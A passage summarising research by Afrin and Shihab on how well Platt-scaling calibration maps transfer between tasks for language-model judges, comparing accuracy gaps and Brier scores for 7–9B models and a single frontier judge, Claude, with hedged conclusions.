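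The accuracy gap was also a clearer warning sign for the 7–9B judges. Among them, a larger gap went with a worse Brier score under Platt scaling after accounting for other measures. The 95% interval for this effect excluded zero, while the first group's interval did not. One would expect this if bad uncorrected scores can hide the harm from a wrong base rate.

The evidence on frontier models is very limited. It comes from one judge, Claude, and 56 transfers, which reuse the same small sets of questions and answers. For Claude, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score was 0.36, with an interval that included zero. Afrin and Shihab call the results for this judge descriptive and the trend towards more harm in stronger judges "suggestive, not established".

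The quality of the uncorrected scores explains the trend better than the number of parameters does. The first group already included two 7-billion-parameter models, and its average gain from borrowed Platt maps was uncertain. Even Claude's uncorrected score of 0.232 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5, so these results may not apply to a frontier model on a task where it is already well calibrated.
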